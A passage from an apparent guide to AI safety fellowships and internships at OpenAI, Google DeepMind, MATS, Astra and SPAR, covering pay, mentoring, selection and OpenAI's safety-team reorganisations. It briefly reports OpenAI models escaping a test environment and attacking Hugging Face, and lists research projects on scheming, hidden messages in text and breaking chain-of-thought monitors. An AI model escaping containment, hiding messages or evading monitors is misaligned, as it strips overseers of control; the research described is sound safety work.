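OpenAI listed the fellowship's research priorities as safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and severe forms of misuse. Most of these concern systems that companies already sell or will soon. The 2023 Fast Grants started from the prospect of superintelligence within ten years, and two of their prominent topics, weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability, aren't on the new list. The list is open-ended, so a fellow could still propose them, but some of the newer priorities, such as testing how a released model behaves as an agent, are easier to study with API credits alone.

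Fellows have no formal power over how OpenAI uses their results or releases its models. Campus Technology noted that researchers in such programs usually advise, without authority over product releases, and that OpenAI hadn't explained how it would use fellows' findings in product decisions. A good benchmark can still influence a company that never promised to use it, because competitors and customers may adopt it.

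OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. As of early October 2026, it doesn't appear to have published their names, and it didn't say beforehand how many it would take. The first papers and datasets are due by February 2027, so it is too early to judge the program's research.

### The New Yorker report and the closed safety teams

A few hours before OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media, the New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", an investigation of about 16,000 words by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Farrow and Marantz later discussed the article with a Lawfare editor in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*.

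Reporters wrote that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. They also found that it had dropped safety from the most significant activities listed in its nonprofit tax filings and removed the word "safely" from its mission statement there. When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) discussed these findings alongside the new program and noted that the program kept researchers at arm's length and did not restore the internal teams.

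The New Yorker reported an even lower figure for the Superalignment team's computing power than Fortune's sources had implied. Tech Brew summarized the figure as one to two percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

After closing its Superalignment team, OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when that team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. It closed a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months. The New Yorker's investigation brought these decisions to a much larger audience on the day OpenAI wanted to talk about supporting safety research.

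OpenAI had not publicly answered the specific claims when The Next Web reported on them. Tech Brew recounted that Altman had said in the article that he felt out of tune with much traditional AI safety work, and that the company would still do safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". According to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, he later reflected publicly on the investigation, recent attacks on his home and public unease about AI.

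Farrow drew attention to the timing on social media. OpenAI probably did not create the fellowship to deflect criticism, because it had already arranged a partner, a workspace, an application form and dates ten months ahead, which takes longer than a few hours. But it could have chosen the announcement date because of the article, which it knew was coming because the reporters had asked it for interviews. No public evidence shows whether it did.

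Before OpenAI closed it, the Superalignment team had staff inside the company, the authority of a chief scientist and a claim, though poorly honoured, on a fifth of the company's computing power. Each fellow has a mentor and up to $15,000 a month. Fellows have the advantage of publishing without working to a product schedule, but they can't study a model before the company decides whether to release it.

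### What changed while the fellows were applying and starting

OpenAI reorganized its safety work again between the application deadline and the first day of the fellowship. In July, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left, and the company put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

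The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. The report came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), updated to include the denial, noted that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. They disagree about whether this still amounts to a team.

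A fellow working on biological misuse, one of the severe harms on OpenAI's list, may find a mentor with clear responsibility for that subject. She could have more trouble finding someone who considers how it combines with the other risks.

Around the start of October, about three weeks into the fellowship, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, an independent organization that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him, without details, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, but that he believed it was for his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations. All three feared that the firings would make colleagues afraid to speak.

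OpenAI rejected this. Its research leaders said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They also said the company was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported both accounts, but neither side has published enough detail for an outsider to tell which is right.

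The dispute has no known connection with the fellowship, but it concerns the kind of conversation fellows depend on. Every week a mentor has to decide how much he can tell a fellow who has no internal access, such as whether a result matches what he has seen inside the company or whether a colleague has already tried the idea. If OpenAI's staff now think they could be fired for misjudging this, mentors will probably be more guarded, whatever the truth about the three researchers. A fellow can partly protect herself by asking at the start what her mentor may discuss, and by choosing a project she could finish with public models if he left.

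## Safety internships and student posts at Google DeepMind and other companies

Google DeepMind hires newcomers mainly as students, on a salary and for a few months at a time. As employees, they may be able to work with models that outside fellows cannot access. But students who want to work on safety have to find a team that does it.

### Posts for late 2026 and 2027

Google offers students two kinds of research post. The Student Researcher Program takes students at any level and places them at Google DeepMind, Google Research, Google Cloud and elsewhere in the company. Research internships are for PhD students a year or two from finishing. In a listing for Canada, *Research Intern, PhD, Summer 2027* (2026), Google directs students in earlier years to the Student Researcher Program.

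| Post | Who can apply | Length | Pay, as a yearly rate | Apply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student Researcher, United States | PhD students | Depends on the project | $118,000 to $157,000 | 27 November 2026 |
| Student Researcher, United States | Bachelor's and master's students | Depends on the project | $98,000 to $131,000 | 27 November 2026 |
| Research Intern, Canada | PhD students in their second-to-last year | 12 to 14 weeks | 120,000 Canadian dollars | 26 February 2027 |
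| Research Scientist Intern in Zürich, Munich or Paris | PhD students in their last two years at a university in Europe, the Middle East or Africa | 13 to 17 weeks | 66,000 euros in France | 23 October 2026 |

An intern in Canada would earn roughly 28,000 to 32,000 Canadian dollars for the summer. Google also offers the PhD research internship in the United States, where it pays interns the same rate as PhD student researchers. It reviews applications as they arrive and may close the North American posts early if it fills all the projects.

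The best-paid student researchers earn about $3,000 a week, less than the $3,850 Anthropic has been paying its fellows, but they get employee benefits. Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Fall 2026* (2026) lists health, dental and vision insurance, sick leave and 13 paid holidays a year. Google's *Student Researcher, BS/MS, Fall 2026* lists the same benefits with lower pay.

Google's descriptions of the working arrangements differ somewhat. Google DeepMind's page for the 2025–2026 cycle asked for 12 to 24 weeks, at least four days a week, in the same office as the host team. In Google's US listings for fall 2026, the hours, length and choice of office or remote work depend on the project and the host, though students must stay in the US. A student who can't move away from university for half a year should settle the length and location with the host before accepting.

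The US Student Researcher posts don't lead directly to a permanent job. Google calls them "non-conversion eligible" and recommends them to students who won't be looking for full-time work straight afterwards. The Canadian and European internships don't have that condition, but in those two listings Google describes the work of Google Research and never mentions DeepMind. A PhD student in her second-to-last year who wants both a safety project and a job may therefore have to choose between them.

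The most recent Student Researcher round in Europe and Africa closed on 26 February 2026. Google's *Student Researcher, 2026* covered eight cities, including London, Zürich, Accra and Nairobi, and accepted degrees outside computer science, such as economics or linguistics. In October 2026, *Google Student Researcher Program 2027* (Isaac O, 2026) advertised a new round on a website for young applicants. The site seems to reuse the same page every year, so students should wait for the listing on Google's careers page before relying on any dates.

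Google DeepMind also ran a program for master's students in Paris and Grenoble, with six-month projects starting in spring 2026. Students joined its Frontier AI unit to work on what the company's *Master Level Student Researcher, France* called the next generation of AI algorithms, which sounds much closer to capabilities work than to safety. The company said the posts could lead to a PhD supervised jointly with a French university, though not automatically.

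### Getting into a safety team

DeepMind used to advertise safety internships separately. For its *Research Scientist Intern 2023 (Safety)* post, it invited PhD students to spend 16 to 20 weeks investigating how current and future AI systems might fail and developing safeguards, through experiments or theory. They could start in any month. Applicants for that post knew what kind of research they would be doing, but they can't be sure of that with today's general application, which Google asked students to send only once in the last European round.

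Students can still reach the safety teams through the general program. In June 2026, Timo Kaufmann, a PhD student at LMU Munich, began a six-month position as a student researcher at Google DeepMind in London, according to LMU Munich's *Timo Kaufmann at Google DeepMind as a Student Researcher* (2026). He joined the team for amplified oversight, the company's name for scalable oversight. This single case doesn't show how many such places there are.

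The best way for applicants to influence the match may be to name the people they want to work with. Richard Everett, a former intern who became a researcher at DeepMind, said in an interview the company published ahead of its 2023 internships that he had listed particular researchers in his application. After his technical interview, he got to speak with them about his earlier work and possible projects. He had been rejected the year before, so reapplying may also be worthwhile.

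Another applicant contacted a team before applying. In Glassdoor's *Student Researcher Interview* (2025), an anonymous student who interviewed in February 2024 reported one technical interview on the fundamentals of machine learning, one interview with a specific team, and no coding test. The student warned that others' experiences might differ because of that earlier contact. One anonymous review is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Everett's story.

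Students have also had a more direct route in London, the *DeepMind Student Intern Interest Form*, which Google DeepMind staff used to gauge interest in internships combining machine learning with safety, security and privacy. They asked students to describe a recent project of their own and someone else's project that they had enjoyed reading about. The form is undated, so students may want to check whether anyone still reads the answers.

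Writing to the heads of a safety team is less promising. Rohin Shah leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, Google DeepMind's main team for severe risks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) asked people not to email them individually with questions about jobs, because they couldn't keep up with the messages. A student will probably do better by writing to a researcher whose paper she has tried to reproduce, or by getting an introduction from her supervisor. Everett said he also met potential interns at conferences.

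Farquhar and Shah are flexible about location but think most people on their team will be most productive in San Francisco or London. Google asks student applicants where they would like to work, and those who prefer another city, such as Ann Arbor or Nairobi, are probably less likely to join the team.

Farquhar and Shah say the team concentrates on AI systems much more capable than today's and looks for evidence that could settle a disagreement rather than demonstrations meant to persuade. For example, the team studied when it is risky to train a model on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, instead of building a demonstration in which such training goes wrong. Its members now plan to work more on models whose reasoning people can't read. A student with a relevant thesis chapter could make a much more specific case to a host than one who only says she cares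 about safety.

The team's permanent jobs are harder for a newcomer to get. Farquhar and Shah's July call included no student or fixed-term posts. They wrote that some roles depend more on engineering skill than on research experience. However, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), for a London post, required three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research. People with less experience can try the student program or an outside program where Google DeepMind staff mentor participants.

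### From the application to the end of the post

Applicants must prove that they are enrolled in a degree, send a CV and transcript, and have experience in at least one area of computer science. For student researchers, published papers and earlier research posts help but are not required. The physics student considered earlier, with her Python simulations, could probably meet the minimum through data science or software engineering, but her CV would have to make that clear to a recruiter who doesn't know physics.

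In its Canadian internship listing, Google warns that a reply can take more than 90 days and says it uses AI tools to help assess candidates. It makes sense for anyone planning a summer around an offer to apply early and keep an alternative open. According to Everett, interns at that time had a technical interview and then one with the team, and the whole process took a few months.

Interns and hosts usually work out the project together. Everett said his team, which studied game theory and groups of interacting agents, developed projects with its interns so that the interns could make the work their own. Google is more restrictive in its listings, where it says that student projects follow the company's scientific priorities. In a 2025 Google DeepMind hiring post, Shah wrote that most permanent staff on the AGI Safety and Alignment Team could choose what to work on if they convinced him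 it could plausibly reduce risk and found enough colleagues to join them. An intern would have to do much the same with her host, but in the first week or two.

Everett found it hard as an intern to choose one project among so many, and he said others did too. An intern with 12 weeks can spend less of that time choosing if she reads the team's recent papers before she starts and sends her host two or three ideas, including one small enough to finish.

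In their public work, interns on Everett's team built new simulated environments, contributed to research on the board game Stratego and used game theory to study language models. Their research on inputs that make a trained agent fail was the closest to safety. Everett was describing an earlier period and a team outside safety, so his examples are a better guide to the scope of an intern's project than to what a student could publish now.

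Large companies normally check research papers before their employees submit them, partly to keep confidential information out. In its listings, Google doesn't promise student researchers a publication. Shah acknowledged in 2025 that bureaucracy at Google DeepMind sometimes blocked things "for silly reasons", but said staff could take important cases to more senior people. He thought the main drawback was delay, which his researchers could manage by working on several projects in parallel.

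If the company approves an intern's paper after she has gone back to university, she may still be able to publish it, but she will probably have lost access to the model she studied. If a reviewer then asks for another experiment, she needs someone at the company to run it. It helps to ask the host at the start how long approval usually takes, and which results she could publish if the company held back the rest.

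### What interns can use

Working inside the company matters most for projects that need a lab's strongest models. Shah wrote in 2025 that his team should favor research that Google DeepMind might put into practice or that takes advantage of being in a lab. The second kind requires a lot of computing power, the weights of the best models or confidential knowledge about the latest research. Farquhar and Shah added in 2026 that staff also have information about how the company's models were made. Outside fellows can't get this information from an API, and it can affect how researchers interpret an experiment. For example, a researcher who knows how a model was trained has a much better chance of finding out why it conceals something.

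Both posts describe what permanent staff can use. A student's access depends on what her host team allows and what her project requires, and a few months may not be long enough to get permission for unusual access. She should ask which model she will study, and whether she will have its weights or only its answers, before she agrees to a project.

Google's systems also take time to learn. Shah acknowledged that experiments at Google DeepMind took longer to repeat than during his PhD, and that the software libraries broke more often. He attributed most of this to the scale of the computing. He wrote that tasks that would be easy elsewhere are moderately difficult at Google, but so are some that would be impossible elsewhere. Outside tools are faster for small models that fit on a single processor, and his team tries to use them early in such research.

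Learning a lab's systems takes up a larger share of a 12-week post than of a permanent job. A student interested in how a tiny network learns arithmetic could study that at her university, without spending part of an internship learning systems she didn't need. The internship makes more sense if she wants to test a way of supervising a very large model that she can't get access to elsewhere. Shah is more likely to steer projects that don't depend on the lab's advantages toward outside collaborators.

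### University placements, earlier residencies and other companies

Google DeepMind's Research Ready scheme, run with the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Hg Foundation, pays for undergraduates in the UK to do a first research job at a university rather than at the company. The University of Cambridge offered eight-week placements in July and August 2026. Each student worked on an AI project with a researcher in the computer science department and had a PhD student as a second mentor.

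The University of York runs placements more closely connected to safety, through a center for robotics software and a doctoral training center devoted to safe AI. It had five places, open to students from across the UK, with a stipend, help with travel and free accommodation on campus. Students don't get to use a lab's models, but they can gain the research experience that Google prefers in its own applicants.

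People who have already graduated can't use any of these student routes. Companies used to offer graduates more options. Google Brain, a research team that later merged with DeepMind, started a one-year residency in 2016, which Google expanded into the Google AI Residency. Facebook and Microsoft also ran AI residencies. These programs taught machine-learning research in general, so a resident interested in safety had to find a supervisor who shared the interest. The OpenAI Residency is a close modern equivalent and has the same drawback for safety applicants.

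Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have also long hired PhD students as research interns. Applicants can ask the recruiter which team they would join and what its last few papers were about, because a general research internship can easily turn out to be capabilities work.

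## Working with lab researchers through outside programs

Newcomers can also work with a lab's researchers through an outside program. A nonprofit usually chooses and supports the participants, while researchers from many employers supervise them. Three such programs, MATS, the Astra Fellowship and SPAR, have had mentors from frontier labs.

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, runs three full-time cohorts a year, mostly in Berkeley and London. Constellation, which also supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety fellows, runs Astra, a five-month fellowship in Berkeley. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is remote and part-time, and its participants spend three months on a project.

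### How a stream works

MATS mentors recruit through streams, each with one or more mentors, a research agenda, and a description of the people they want. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, is the named mentor for a London stream on scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from the people overseeing it. The stream's listing, MATS's *Google DeepMind*, includes more than 20 sample projects, such as testing whether a model can pass hidden messages in ordinary-looking text or trying to break a method of monitoring a model's chain of thought.

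Mentors used to do most of the choosing. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, candidates in 2025 had to apply separately to each stream, and a stream could set its own further tests. Since summer 2026, MATS has first screened all applicants centrally. Mentors then read the remaining applications, often interview candidates or give them a work test, and rank those they would take. Applicants also rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to decide on offers.

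About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, according to its unsigned analysis of that round, *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. Mentors considered 1,059 of them, and MATS made about 120 offers. Under the new system, lab researchers who mentor alongside their jobs have far fewer applications to read, but they can't choose an unusual candidate whom the central tests eliminated.

How fellows get their projects depends on the stream. In the Anthropic stream, staff pitch ideas at the start of the program, and fellows have about a week to try some out before they submit their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, according to MATS's *Anthropic*. Google DeepMind's mentors share a list of projects shortly before the program begins, ask fellows to rank the projects and their preferred teammates, and then form teams of two or three.

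Anthropic and OpenAI mentors recruited together for summer 2026 through a shared application, according to MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*. The two companies now have separate streams. Candidates can still apply to both, since MATS doesn't limit how many streams they can apply to within the tracks (broad research areas) where they pass the early stages.

Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. In the Anthropic stream, the primary mentor also makes the main decisions at key milestones. MATS employs research managers who meet most fellows and mentors weekly, track progress and help when a project gets stuck. Constellation gives Astra fellows separate weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager. This lets lab researchers spend the mentoring hour on research, because the research manager can handle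 the schedule.

The program pays the fellow. MATS offers its January 2027 cohort $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing in technical streams. Astra pays $8,400 a month and provides about $15,000 a month for computing to fellows doing experimental work.

### Neel Nanda's stream, from test to paper

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has supervised about 60 MATS participants. His stream has its own early deadline and a training phase that most others lack. His winter 2026 group finished the main program about seven months after the application deadline.

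In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asked candidates to begin by spending about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They then sent him a write-up with a summary of what they had learned. He supplied advice, past examples and a list of suggested problems. The task covers much of what a researcher does in a small project, including deciding what is worth studying, and it lets people without papers show what they can do. Rejected candidates will have spent a weekend or more on it.

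About 32 people then joined a paid, five-week online exploration phase from 29 September to 31 October 2025. Nanda told them to expect "unstructured, self-driven learning". They spent the last two weeks on a research sprint in pairs, and he invited the roughly eight people with the best sprint projects to the next phase.

Those eight did 12 weeks of paid, in-person research, from 5 January to 27 March 2026. Nanda met each pair for an hour and a half a week and supervised them as they wrote a paper. Four pairs would take six hours of his week, and each would get 18 hours with him over the whole phase. That isn't much for a first paper, so a good deal depends on what the partners can work out between meetings.

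Nanda was also training the next group by then. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) lists an exploration phase from 2 February to 6 March, in the middle of the winter group's research. He expects the 32 people in the new group to teach themselves, perhaps partly because he could hardly teach them closely alongside the winter group and a full-time job.

Three-quarters of the people in the exploration phase don't go on to work with Nanda. They still have five weeks' pay and a finished sprint project, and some get a second chance. Arthur Conmy, who runs another interpretability stream, said in his summer 2026 listing that he would interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda couldn't take.

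Nanda chooses research problems that people can study on today's models, and he is open to different methods. A pair might examine a model's internal calculations or simply edit its chain of thought to see how the answer changes. They might also use interpretability to keep a model from recognizing that it is being tested. This work suits people outside a lab because they can do much of it on openly released models.

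One of Nanda's earlier fellows, Joseph Bloom, now leads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In an account on MATS's own site, Bloom calls the program "the best way to rapidly upskill and build a network in AI safety". Conmy also came through MATS. He later worked at Google DeepMind and is now at Anthropic, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*.

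### How many of the mentors work at labs

The following counts use the programs' own mentor lists. Each person counts once per program, under the employer listed beside their name, so someone on leave from a university to work at a lab counts as lab staff, and a former lab employee who now works elsewhere doesn't. Anthropic's list is for the autumn 2026 cohort of MATS. OpenAI's list dates from around when applications for that cohort closed, and MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* calls it tentative.

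| Mentor list | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, the three company streams | 11 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Astra, empirical research | 1 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Astra, strategy and governance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 34 |

A MATS cohort has about 100 mentors, so at least three in ten seem to come from these three companies. The true share is probably higher because some lab researchers, such as Conmy and Nanda, have run streams under their own names. But most MATS mentors work elsewhere, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, at universities, or in government.

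The number of mentors doesn't show how many places each company has. The 18 OpenAI mentors might share a handful of fellows, since most fellows in that stream work with one or two people. Google DeepMind's stream has only one named mentor, but Nanda alone has taken about eight fellows in a round.

Only three of Astra's 45 mentors work at a lab. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, all three take part through their own company's safety fellowship, which Constellation helps to run. Applicants who want a mentor at Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore do better to apply to that company's own program. Astra's other empirical mentors include five from Redwood Research, and 13 of its 34 strategy mentors work at Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work.

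Astra may once have offered more to applicants hoping to work with lab researchers. *Astra Fellowship* advertised mentors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for the cohort that began in January 2026, but didn't specify how many there were or how they would take part. The labs may since have moved their mentoring into their own programs.

Mentors from frontier labs are harder to count at SPAR, which names its mentors' employers but doesn't say how many mentors come from each. For its spring 2026 round of more than 130 projects, SPAR named Google DeepMind and five organizations that aren't frontier labs, including the research institute RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. SPAR looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a former MATS participant, so most of its participants probably work with someone early in a research career.

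Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three people, including Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the two OpenAI researchers on Astra's mentor list. Korbak was also on the tentative mentor list for the MATS cohort that began on 28 September.

### What a lab mentor can offer

A lab researcher who mentors a fellow in an outside program is still the lab's employee and, at least in practice, needs its permission. The large company streams suggest that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give it, and Anthropic runs the session at which its staff pitch projects. A researcher who mentors under her own name may have a more personal arrangement, so her fellow can reasonably ask whether the company has approved the project as well as the mentoring.

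The mentor also has to keep her company's secrets. A fellow may notice this only when the mentor suggests dropping an idea but can't explain why. After the firings at OpenAI, a careful mentor may prefer projects she can discuss fully using published work.

Even when a fellow has no contract with her mentor's company, a paper they co-author presumably has to go through the company's usual review, with the kind of delay that Rohin Shah described at Google DeepMind. A fellow with a conference deadline needs to finish her draft early. Leaving the mentor's name off the paper wouldn't solve the problem if some of the ideas came from confidential work, and it would deny the mentor credit she had earned.

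Ownership of the work can be just as awkward. Many of these mentors work in California, where the law lets employees keep inventions they make in their own time with their own equipment, unless the inventions relate to the employer's business. That exception would cover most of what a safety researcher does with a fellow, so the company may have a claim on the mentor's ideas and code, even if it has none on the fellow's.

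Like most fellows at the labs themselves, fellows in outside programs should plan on external access and shouldn't expect to use a lab's unreleased models just because their mentor does. External access is enough for most of the Google DeepMind examples, such as building an evaluation or training a small model organism.

Some of OpenAI's example projects leave it unclear whether the fellow would handle the data herself or the mentor would run that part and pass on the results. They include studies that use "production data", meaning data from products in use, to build tests of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, and projects that would turn safety research into working tools around Codex, the company's coding agent. The fellow needs to know who will handle the data before she commits, because she may have to repeat the analysis after the program ends.

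### Choice and independence, for less money

Applicants to an outside program can compare mentors across employers. The physics student considered earlier could apply both to Nanda's stream and to the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that looks for people with strong mathematics. Anthropic's own fellowship would offer her only Anthropic's projects and mentors. Applicants don't always get the stream they want, though. By MATS's count, 108 people accepted an offer for summer 2026, of whom 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three.

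Being paid by an outside program also protects fellows if their mentor quits or loses his job. The stipend doesn't depend on the mentor's employer, and the research manager can help look for another supervisor. The program can also keep paying after the main phase. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month and says that more than 80 percent of those who apply get one. Fellows can use that time to finish a paper without persuading the mentor's company to fund it. Lab mentors may still bring their employers' priorities with them, even though the program pays the stipend.

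An outside program may also suit projects that a company would be unlikely to start. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean met Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, through Astra. The scenario they began developing there became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI development could go badly. Lifland and Dean later co-founded the AI Futures Project with Kokotajlo, and both now mentor at Astra.

A MATS fellow starting in January 2027 will receive a stipend of about $19,000 over 12 weeks, compared with about $46,000 at Anthropic's last confirmed rate. MATS also provides free housing and meals, which make up part of the difference, especially in Berkeley. Astra fellows get $42,000 over five months, about half the monthly rate of Anthropic's fellows, and have to find their own housing.

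The gap between MATS's and Anthropic's computing budgets has nearly closed, at least on paper. For autumn 2026, MATS offered $8,000 a month, about half of Anthropic's $15,000. Its new maximum for technical streams is slightly higher than Anthropic's budget. However, the MATS home page lists $24,000 for the whole program, which works out to the old monthly rate, so fellows planning expensive experiments should get their own figures in writing.

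Lab mentors often have less time for fellows than mentors elsewhere. Conmy schedules one hour a week with his fellows as a group, though he often arranges extra meetings. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and commonly for two or three. Outside programs are harder to compare with the labs' own fellowships because the companies don't advertise a minimum number of mentoring hours.

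Mentors tend to want people who can already work quickly and independently. Conmy writes that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone "how to execute fast from scratch". Anthropic's mentors want people who can run many experiments quickly, and Google DeepMind's mentors expect fellows to make small decisions on their own most of the time. Someone who still needs daily help with code would probably struggle in any of these streams, even with a good mentor.

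Participants' accounts are more positive but less useful for this purpose. Aryan Bhatt, who now runs a team at Redwood Research and mentors at Astra, says he worked closely with his own Astra mentor, Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, and learned a lot about doing good research. Harry Mayne, from the spring 2026 cohort, praises how Owain Evans of Truthful AI taught him to conduct and explain experiments. Neither mentor works at a lab, and Constellation chose both accounts for its own page. Applicants can learn more by asking a lab mentor's former fellows how often meetings fell through and how long their papers took to clear review.

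SPAR requires a smaller commitment, which a doctoral student may be able to fit around her thesis. Mentors choose how much time to give, from 2 to 10 hours a week. The program had about 1,500 applications for spring 2026, and one project drew 249 the previous autumn, so SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends less popular projects that match the applicant's existing skills. The physics student might find one that needs simulations. She probably wouldn't get a mentor from a lab, but she would have a first safety project to show when she applied to work with a lab researcher.

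## How applicants are selected

Anthropic puts applicants to its safety fellowship through three stages: an application with references, technical tests and interviews, and a research discussion. It then matches the people it accepts with mentors. OpenAI also uses technical tests and interviews, but more candidates have publicly described Anthropic's process. Most of them wrote anonymously after Anthropic rejected them. They know what happened in each round, but their explanations of why they failed are partly guesses.

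### Constellation's part in the process

Constellation, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs Astra, has handled applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship. In its listing for the mid-2026 cohorts, Anthropic called Constellation its "official recruiting partner" and told candidates to expect emails from it. The same listing ends with a standard notice warning all job applicants that Anthropic's recruiters write only from anthropic.com addresses, so a careful candidate could easily ignore a genuine email from Constellation.

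OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its Safety Fellowship. It gave applicants a constellation.org address for questions but said that "we" would review all submissions, so it isn't clear how much of the selection Constellation did.

Constellation also offers a funded visiting fellowship of three to six months for people already working full time in AI safety, a three-month Generator Residency for generalists, and an incubator for new organizations.

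Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has been a major funder of Constellation. According to its *Constellation — Coworking Space*, it recommended $3 million in June 2023 for a shared office in Berkeley used by people from roughly 20 organizations. It later added $3.2 million in general support. Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* lists the largest sum, two grants totaling $16.75 million, dated June 2024 and partly for residencies and fellowships. Together the grants come to about $23 million. These records don't cover anything the companies may pay Constellation for running their programs.

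### The application and references

Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship send a resume, work samples, references and an explanation of why their chosen research area interests them, according to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026).

Anthropic published two groups of selection criteria for the first cohort. Technical excellence covered experience in machine learning or software engineering, outstanding results in a degree or competition, and substantial open-source work. Research potential covered earlier research, fast coding and clear communication. Anthropic encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet every criterion.

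Finished work that a stranger can inspect is probably the best evidence of both. The physics student mentioned earlier could link to one of her simulations and include instructions for running it, along with a page on what she tried first and why it failed. A reviewer who doesn't know physics would learn more from that than from the titles of her papers.

Applicants benefit from rereading their applications before any interview. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged applications to seven programs, including Astra. In the Astra interview, a Google DeepMind researcher asked about a research proposal in the application that yeedrag hadn't thought about for some time. yeedrag called this a big blunder but still got an offer.

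Anthropic seems to have moved its reference checks earlier. In the first round, it asked referees for written comments at about the time of the second coding interview and wanted to phone them during the final stage, according to *I failed my Anthropic interview*, by a pseudonymous blogger (Fail. Learn. Repeat., 2025). A candidate who interviewed in September 2025 had to send referees a form personally. By March 2026, another candidate reported that Anthropic had contacted referees at the start and sent the coding test only after they replied. Both later accounts are in Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025).

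It makes sense to get referees' agreement before applying and to tell them who will write to them. One London candidate reported needing at least three referees. They needn't work in AI safety. One applicant, yeedrag, used a professor who had supervised a paper on another subject and a manager from a summer job at an insurance company, where yeedrag had researched attacks on AI systems. Personal connections may still help in some programs. Constellation encourages applicants to its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* to name a referee from its own network if they can, which is easier for people who already know the field.

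### Using AI in an application

Anthropic once barred job applicants from using AI at all. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company wanted to learn what candidates valued and why they wanted to work there. It relaxed the ban in July 2025 and linked to the new rules from its 2026 fellowship listing.

Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) allows applicants to use Claude to improve their resume and answers, but they should write the first draft themselves. They may also use it to research the company and practise for interviews, but not in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic tells them they can.

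Under these rules, the physics student could ask Claude to cut the jargon from her own description of her simulation work, but not to write her reasons for wanting to study interpretability. Anthropic said it would keep reviewing the rules, so they may have changed, and she should check the current version.

Anthropic uses Claude to write interview questions, transcribe interviews and find people to recruit. It says that it doesn't let Claude make hiring decisions and doesn't train Claude on candidates' data.

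### The coding test

Candidates take a 90-minute online test on CodeSignal, a platform for screening programmers. They build one program in four levels, and the next level opens only when their code passes every check on the current one. One candidate had to design a file system and another an in-memory database. A candidate building a database might first write functions to store and fetch records, and later make the records expire after a set time.

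The test mostly measures how fast someone can write ordinary code that works. Anthropic told a candidate in January 2025 that correctness, completion and speed mattered but tidiness didn't. yeedrag, who scored the maximum of 600 on the same kind of test for MATS, recommends practising code that is easy to change, because later levels require changes to earlier code. A candidate who puts everything into one long function at the first level may have to rewrite it at the third.

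People tend to fail by running out of time or getting stuck. Anthropic rejected one Glassdoor reviewer who completed three of the four levels. Another missed the last level because of a single failed check. The blogger decided that clever algorithms were a distraction and finished with two minutes left. A second attempt in September 2025 took only about 35 minutes, and the blogger suspected that the first had been on a bad day.

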